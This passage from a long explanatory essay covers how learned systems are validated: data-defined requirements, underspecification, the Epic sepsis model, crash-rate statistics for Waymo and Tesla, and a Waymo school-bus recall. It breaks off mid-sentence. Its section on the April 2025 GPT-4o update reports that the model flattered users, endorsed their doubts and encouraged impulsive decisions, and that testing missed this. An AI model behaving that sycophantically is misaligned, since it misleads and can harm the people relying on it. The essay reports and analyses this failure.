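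On these assumptions, a network that misses 10 per cent of images is good enough for an aircraft, although that rate sounds too high. A network that had improved from missing 40 per cent to missing 20 per cent would not be good enough, because by the same formula it would fail to confirm about four signs in 1,000, roughly twenty times the limit.

The assumption of independence is the weak point. The 12 images show the same sign a fraction of a second apart, so fog or glare that hides it in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses either all 12 images or none, a 10 per cent miss rate means the system fails at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but defends the assumption as a way of setting requirements and says that engineers must then verify the system on realistic, correlated data.

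That defence is only partly convincing. A network could meet the 10 per cent requirement on shuffled images and still break the limit on signs, so the evidence has to come from complete approaches to real signs. Pai also leaves false alarms to future work, and concedes that omitting them makes the present requirements too optimistic. Even so, the method provides a pass mark with a reason behind it, which an average score does not.

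### Requirements that exist only in the data

An engineer can check the requirement "miss at most 10 per cent of images" only against a particular collection of images. As with pedestrians, examples stand in for a written description of the sign. In their slides *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) call the training data the "de facto requirements" and ask how anyone would know that they are complete.

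In conventional engineering, a team can check that each requirement has a test, so a missing test is easy to spot. But suppose a carmaker collects all its images in a city where nobody rides horses, then randomly holds some out for testing and trains a model on the rest. Horses appear in neither the training images nor the test images, and no document mentions them. The model passes this clean test, and an auditor who checked every item on file would find nothing missing.

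Koopman and Wagner are particularly worried about "moderately rare" cases, which a fleet will meet but a data collection may not include. A model may not treat such a case like the similar ones it was trained on, because inputs that look almost the same to a person may not produce almost the same output. The slides reproduce pictures of a car and a bus that networks recognised, beside altered copies that the same networks did not recognise. The changes were so slight that they had to be magnified to be visible.

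The National Academies report similarly concludes that a specification made of data will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on an assumption that the model will respond sensibly to inputs that fall between its examples. The report mentions a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied heavily on snow in the background. Nobody had written a requirement to ignore the snow, because a person writing for human readers wouldn't think of it.

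One option is to put written requirements back into the system, outside the learned part. Koopman and Wagner suggest pairing the model with a monitor, a piece of conventional software that shuts the vehicle down safely if the model's output would take it outside fixed bounds. All the safety requirements then apply to the monitor, which engineers can verify in the usual way. Koopman and Wagner report considerable success with this approach, for example in a monitor that stops an unmanned vehicle from going too fast.

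Speed is an easy case, though, because a monitor can read it from a sensor. A monitor that keeps the car away from pedestrians needs their locations, which usually come from another learned model. The National Academies report points out the same difficulty with software that checks whether a car is still within its operational domain. If the car may drive only in clear weather and a learned model detects fog, that model will also make mistakes.

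### Why models with equal scores can behave differently

More complete data would help but would not guarantee that training produces the model the developer wants. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to an equation with many solutions. For example, nothing in *x* + *y* = 10 favours 3 and 7 over 4 and 6. Similarly, a training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on a held-out test. Which one the developer gets then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that determines the parameters' starting values.

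This differs from a more familiar problem, in which the data reward the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink did help to predict the diagnosis in those pictures, so the highest-scoring model had to use it, and retraining would produce the same fault.

With underspecification, a sound model exists, but unsound models score just as well and nothing in the procedure selects the sound one. If every bear in the data stands on snow and every dog on grass, a model that classifies by the animal and a model that classifies by the ground get the same score. Their predictions differ only when the pairing changes, as in a photo of a bear on grass.

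To find out how common this is, the researchers repeatedly trained models using procedures of the quality that companies use in their products. They changed only details, such as the random seed, that did not affect the held-out score, then stress-tested the models. In some tests, they calculated the score separately for different groups, such as people with different skin types. In others, they used data that differed from the training data in a known way, such as images with added noise or from another instrument. In a third type, they altered one feature of an input and checked whether the output changed when it should not have.

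Models that scored equally on the held-out test differed on the stress tests. If the training data had been at fault, all the models should have got worse by about the same amount. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of such differences in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

The driverless car example shows why a held-out test can't separate such models. A model that made the same ordinary mistakes as model B but handled the hazard would have a true error rate only 0.001 of a percentage point lower, far less than the 1.4-point margin of a 10,000-item test. A stress test is therefore evidence about the trained model it was run on, not about the recipe that produced it. A developer who stress-tests one model and ships another, trained in the same way to the same score, has not stress-tested the product.

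The paper's results also suggest that developers can insist on sound behaviour without giving up average accuracy, because sound models are often among the high scorers. Developers could train twenty models and keep the one that does best under stress, although they would then need fresh stress tests to measure it fairly. The limitation is the same as with the person in the road, since a stress test covers only a property that somebody has thought to name.

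### The Epic Sepsis Model

A developer may also test a model honestly on one group of patients, with one definition of success, and then sell it to hospitals whose patients and needs differ. The best-documented case concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, used data from three health care organisations to build a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

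Epic reported an AUC ("area under the curve") of between 0.76 and 0.83. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, explain the AUC as the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

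In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, and found an AUC of 0.63. According to Fierce Healthcare, the model's sensitivity at the score the hospital used to trigger an alert was 33 per cent, meaning it missed two-thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It did so even though it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one. It flagged just 183 patients whom doctors had not already treated promptly, the group for whom an alert might have made a difference.

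Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals have to do before using the tool, and that the hospital had set a low alert threshold to catch more cases. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

The definition of sepsis explains more of the difference. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a different question.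 Epic built its model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, but a nurse needs a warning before then.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the timing matters. It scored the same model in three ways on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, changing only which of the model's predictions counted.

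| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent by the first method and slightly worse than chance by the last. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model could use these orders as inputs, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Epic responded, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that several organisations had studied the model in clinical use and published benefits for patients. Such studies are in principle better evidence than any AUC because they measure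 what the hospital cares about. But they apply to hospitals where staff work and respond to the alerts in similar ways.

The model's performance depends on the hospital as well as the definition. Patel and colleagues pooled the outside evaluations of this version, which covered more than 900,000 hospital stays, and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those evaluations, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The two lowest figures came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common.

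### Did the revised sepsis model fix the problem?

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tracked its performance over 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new model was better at every site and on every measure, and this time the outside results broadly agreed with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

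The new model may still not be good enough for a given ward. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 individual alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The score that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so the alarm could behave very differently at a hospital that copied another's threshold. The study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

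The figures also exclude some of the hardest cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. In Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. A hospital there would have no reliable warning for any of them, even if the AUC were high.

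In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy at a group of hospitals in Massachusetts without showing its scores to staff. Over 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They also repeated the check that the first version had failed. On the definition used to train the new model, its AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first order for a lactate test, another common step when doctors suspect sepsis.

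The same study shows how much easy cases can raise an AUC. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Under that training definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted to hospital from the emergency department, so a ward doctor who saw only the overall figure would overestimate how well the model works for their patients.

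Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version of the model that hospitals can run without retraining, using 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 by the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that mattered.

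Dutta and colleagues found a much better 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight-hour horizon. They used a locally trained model and a different calculation, so the two results do not directly conflict. Tuttle and colleagues say that neither way of counting is right for every purpose. A hospital can conclude that the second version deserves a trial, which has to use the hospital's own patients, thresholds and rules for silencing alerts.

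### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Epic's developers measured sepsis, though in a way that did not suit every hospital. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, without measuring how sycophantic it was. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

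OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rating their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models to make highly rated answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

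Before the launch, the model went through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests measured its ability at mathematics, coding and conversation, along with its personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff talked to it at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety tests looked mainly at what a malicious user could do with it, and at its answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide.
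- A small number of real users tried it in a comparison with the existing model.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and launched the model.

Unlike the carmaker with no pictures of horses, OpenAI had a written requirement. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In systems engineering terms, OpenAI had left a requirement unverified, and no other part of the review could substitute for the missing test.

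The user trial is the more instructive failure because it came closest to validation, with real people using the product for their own purposes. However, it recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use, and sycophancy can improve all of these results. A bigger trial would have reduced the statistical noise and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. If the model encouraged someone to quit a job in a rage, that person might well give the conversation a thumbs-up, since the damage would come later.

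The number of users made the mistake more serious. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A harm that affected one user in 100,000 would reach 5,000 people in a week, but a trial with a few thousand participants would probably include no cases.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, feedback from users and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Monitoring in real use therefore caught the problem quickly, but only after the public had been using the model for several days.

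OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good and the only evidence against the model is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. The company will still depend on testers to notice faults that have no test yet, and on managers who are willing to hold back a model that scores well.

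## How much do fewer incidents in a fleet prove?

Once a product is in use, its developer can count the harm it does, which avoids many of the problems with test scores. A driverless taxi company, for example, has a list of its cars' crashes, so it doesn't have to guess which hazards they will meet. If the list gets shorter from year to year, the company has some reason to think the cars improved. To judge whether they are safe, it also needs to know how far they drove and under what conditions.

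### The rule of three

The simplest record to interpret is one with no failures at all. Suppose a machine has run *n* times without failing, that its chance of failing is the same number *p* on every run, and that one run doesn't affect the next. Then

chance of no failure in *n* runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* were high, such a clean record would be unlikely. Statisticians therefore find the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5 per cent, and rule out anything higher with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

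highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, by treating each mile as a run. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than that, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

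If anyone dies, the fleet has to drive further. After one death, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 and the distance rises to 435 million miles. After two deaths, the number in the formula is 6.3 and the distance is 578 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two harder tasks, measuring the fleet's own failure rate and showing that it is better than the human one:

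| What the fleet has to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What its rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

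The mileage in the last row gives the fleet an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the cars were only 5 per cent less deadly than human drivers, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. The death rate of safer cars is also harder to measure precisely, because deaths are rarer.

The human death rate also changes. Kalra and Paddock noted that it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and thought it might keep falling as vehicle design improved. Instead, it rose to about 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Measured against that rate, a fleet needs only 224 million miles without a death. The requirement fell by 50 million miles because people were driving more dangerously, without any improvement in the fleet's cars.

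Counting something more common than deaths would make the task much easier. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes, which would take about a million miles. Bishop pointed out that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will still have both. This is a good way to get early evidence, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. That may be false if more of them involve pedestrians, whom seat belts do not protect.

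### Why testing cannot reach the lowest failure rates

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described a similar limit for software whose failure could bring down an airliner. A common target for such software is no more than one such failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or a thousand identical computers about 340 years.

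Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. Engineers could extrapolate from the rate at which they find and fix bugs, but nobody can check that the trend continues down to such low failure rates. They could also have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote, so that the others outvote a faulty one. The benefit depends on how often the versions fail together, and measuring this would take about as long as the original test.

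Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same limit that year by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally plausible, and then watches the software run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. Software that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in a million of surviving a billion. An engineer can believe in a much lower failure rate only if they had other reasons for confidence before the test, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof.

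Road travel is a less demanding case. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate in the RAND study is about one per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the aviation target. A large enough fleet can collect that much evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, added about 51 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace would cover 275 million in 16 months. But Waymo can drive so far only because it already carries the public. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers cannot prove cars safe by test-driving them before release, still holds.

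### The Waymo record

Waymo publishes the most extensive record of any driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes of several kinds an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
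|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts using a standard method for rare events. They account for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, chance cannot explain differences this large.

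Waymo has published its method in peer-reviewed journals. The latest paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides the crashes into 11 types. It found no type in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, analyses the crash reports that driverless car companies must send to the federal government. Those reports include scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to mention, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a "maybe" as a yes, which makes the driverless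 cars' record look worse.

Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (ratio 0.32, 95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes it was 81 per cent lower (interval for the ratio 0.11 to 0.32). Reading narratives is subjective, but the researchers' judgements agreed fairly well with what happened. Police were involved in 68 per cent of the reports they considered serious enough and 16 per cent of the rest.

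Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no other company releases enough information about its mileage. They also had to accept Waymo's mileage figures without verifying them, so the study's method and judges are independent, but its data are not entirely so.

### Fewer crashes or easier miles?

A fleet's crash count can fall because its cars drove less, so researchers divide crashes by miles. Both numbers have to cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but it took its incidents from several places and its miles only from California, and some of the incidents were near misses. Its rate is therefore not directly comparable to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. Its raw counts rose very slightly over time while the rate per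 mile fell, but neither trend was distinguishable from chance.

Police and taxi companies also count crashes differently. If two cars collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a taxi company counts only its own car. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's figure with the lower number makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

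Even a correctly calculated rate can fall because the driving got easier. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury-crash rate since the start of its service fell from 0.70 per million miles in its March 2026 figures to 0.67 in its June figures, while its estimate of the human rate fell from 7.25 to 6.71. Waymo weights that estimate by where its cars drive, so the cars probably did more of their driving in areas where people also crash less. The cars had not improved relative to human drivers. In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate fell from 0.91 to 0.86 while the human estimate rose slightly, which is better evidence of progress.

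The choice of human benchmark matters even more than these changes. Waymo and Teoh and colleagues estimated the human injury-crash rate in the same cities and got very different answers:

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS study | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Waymo's reduction, IIHS study | Waymo's reduction, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
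| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 75% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 78% | 65% |
| All cities studied | 1.49 | 3.77 | 81% | 82% |

The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive. Waymo also raised the human rate to account for injuries not reported to the police. Compared with the lower human rate, Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be a reduction of only 47 per cent. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which drives on harder streets and counts every alleged injury, but a less scrupulous company could choose a benchmark that exaggerated its own reduction by just as much.

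The overall results are close, at 81 and 82 per cent, even though the two teams also counted Waymo's crashes differently. Two methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

### Crashes that nobody counts

In June 2025, the federal government raised the threshold for reporting a driverless car crash to something closer to what police require of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues had judged 78 per cent of the older incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report. Reports could therefore drop sharply after that date without any change in the driving, and a company could truthfully announce the drop.

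A company can also fail to report what happened. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise did not fully report the crash, and later accepted a consent order from the federal regulator. Waymo and outside researchers concentrate on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, partly because these are harder to overlook than minor ones.

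Missing reports matter most when the count is small. Waymo requests the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and if the report has not arrived by publication, it marks the crash as "unknown" rather than serious. Its list has only three serious crashes, so three more would double Waymo's rate and cut the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

Human drivers leave far more crashes unreported. American officials estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this. Without the correction, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, so any that human drivers leave unreported would make its true advantage larger than reported.

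### Better than which drivers?

The average human driver is a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, the death rate per mile for everyone else is about 59 per cent of the average. A driverless car that was 30 per cent less deadly than the average driver would still be more dangerous than the average sober driver.

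Nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive, so researchers cannot calculate a precise crash rate for sober drivers. They can, however, compare driverless cars with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. Against the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The tougher comparison made little difference, but Waymo helped to produce the study.

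Waymo has another advantage unrelated to driving skill, because its cars often travel empty between passengers, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Of those, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when someone was inside. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are down by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good answer, and it suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

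### One bad hazard in a good total

Like an average test score, the total of 183 injury crashes could hide a serious fault. If a software error caused an extra 20 injury crashes of one kind, the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 80 per cent. Crash totals also leave out dangerous behaviour that happened not to hurt anyone, such as Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

Breaking the total down by type of crash helps, but leaves few crashes of each type. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes. The interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer around cyclists or much more dangerous. Waymo's longer record gives a clearer result, with nine crashes that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had about 65, a reduction of 86 per cent with an interval of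 74 to 94. Head-on crashes that set off an airbag remain uncertain even after 271 million miles. Waymo had nine where human drivers would have had 13, and the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the human rate to 30 per cent above it. Kusano and colleagues found that no type of crash was significantly worse, but a rare type could be worse without the difference being statistically significant.

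The mix of crash types can also suggest a hazard that isn't there. Rear-end collisions make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes but only about 17 per cent of those expected for human drivers. Yet Waymo has 48 per cent fewer rear-end collisions per mile than human drivers. Their share is larger because other crashes, especially at intersections, fell much further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types because most companies do not publish their mileage, and acknowledges that this comparison does not measure crash rates.

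### Which claim the Waymo record supports

Waymo's driverless cars on ordinary streets in five American cities had far fewer injury crashes per mile, up to June 2026, than the average human driver in the same areas. Allowing for chance, their rate was probably no higher than 0.78 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Because this is a measured rate, not just a ratio between two versions, it can support a safety claim for injury crashes in those conditions if society sets the limit at the human average.

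The claim does not extend to motorways, which Waymo leaves out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, or to snow, which is rare in all five cities. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only roads that have been mapped in advance. The record also does not apply to another company's cars. It pools several years of software releases, so it may not apply to the version now on the road.

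It is also too early to make the same claim about deaths alone. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to analyse them separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, compared with a national human rate that includes motorways. If Waymo's true death rate were 80 per cent below the rate in the RAND study, it would need about 580 million miles to have an 87 per cent chance of proving that its rate was lower at all. At its present pace, it will reach that distance in about a year and a half.

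Waymo says that these results do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It decides that before each release, using a safety case, and later uses the crash record to check whether the process worked. Teoh and colleagues agree that outperforming human drivers does not by itself make a car safe. The safety case should come first because the crash record can reveal a mistake only after people have been hurt.

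### Tesla's 380,000 miles

Tesla's driverless taxi service has a much shorter record. In July 2026, the company announced that the service had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The rule of three puts the highest plausible rate of such incidents at 3 ÷ 0.38, or about 7.9 per million miles.

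Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin, where Tesla launched its service, have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet of ordinary human drivers would have a 29 per cent chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash. Drivers who were twice as dangerous would still do so about one time in twelve. Tesla's record is therefore compatible with a car that is much safer than a human driver and with one that is considerably worse. The record is even weaker evidence because "notable" does not match any category in the human crash statistics.

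By November, a critic of Tesla was claiming that its cars were getting worse. The newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reported that crashes had grown faster than miles, both for the driverless taxis and for Full Self-Driving, which Tesla owners supervise themselves. From the first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, crashes of Teslas using driver-assistance systems in which an airbag deployed rose by 186 per cent off the highway and 160 per cent on it.

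These figures need the same scrutiny as Tesla's. City driving is harder, and its share of the miles driven with Full Self-Driving had risen from 36 to 42 per cent. That shift would raise the overall crash rate, but it cannot account for the increase on highways. If the shares apply to all the crashes counted, Tesla's total mileage would need to have grown about 2.5 times for the city crash rate to stay level, and 2.9 times for the highway rate. The count may also include crashes involving Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, whose miles are not in those shares. Crash rates from supervised driving measure how well the software and an attentive owner do together, and give little idea of what would happen with nobody at the wheel.

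### The case for deploying early

The drawback of demanding this much evidence is that people die in human-driven cars while a developer gathers it. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of American state road safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (2026) that Americans have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

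Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, quantified this objection in 2017. They compared allowing driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo summarises the finding as showing that earlier deployment could prevent more harm. To see why, suppose driverless cars replace human drivers for 10 billion miles a year, over which the humans would kill 109 people. Cars that were 10 per cent safer would kill 98. If developers kept them off the road for ten years to perfect them, about 110 more people would die. Early deployment may also bring the better cars sooner, if developers learn from the extra miles.

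This is a serious argument that anyone who insists on near-perfection has to answer. But it justifies accepting a risk only when the risk is known. If the cars are 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers, the same policy causes 11 more deaths a year instead of preventing 11. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that it would take about 51 billion miles to show that cars with a 10 per cent lower death rate were better than human drivers. The small advantage that makes early deployment attractive is therefore very hard to confirm, and a small disadvantage would be just as hard to notice.

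A regulator doesn't have to wait for 51 billion miles of driving, because injuries provide evidence much sooner than deaths, and a large advantage shows up sooner than a small one. This is why the argument for deployment is now much stronger for Waymo than for Tesla. Adkins, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than one viral video. By that standard, 380,000 miles are also too few.

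Kalra and Paddock also mention a less demanding test, in which a company shows only that its cars are at most a small, agreed amount worse than human drivers. They recommend pilot schemes for new technology, with insurers, government and developers sharing the liability, and rules that regulators revise as results come in. A pilot exposes fewer people to risk while the miles accumulate, but someone must still decide beforehand which crashes to count and at what crash rate to take the cars off the road.

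## Does a repaired or updated version inherit the evidence for the last one?

Waymo's cars drove their 271 million driverless miles on many software releases, most of which are no longer in use. Citing the whole record as evidence that today's cars are safe therefore assumes that each update preserved whatever was safe about the previous version, which one update in the autumn of 2025 failed to do.

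### Waymo and the stopped school buses

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a folding stop sign, called a stop arm, which its driver extends while children get on or off. In Texas, other drivers must stop and wait while these signals are on.

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, this feature did no harm until a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts the behavior of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and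 moved the car on.

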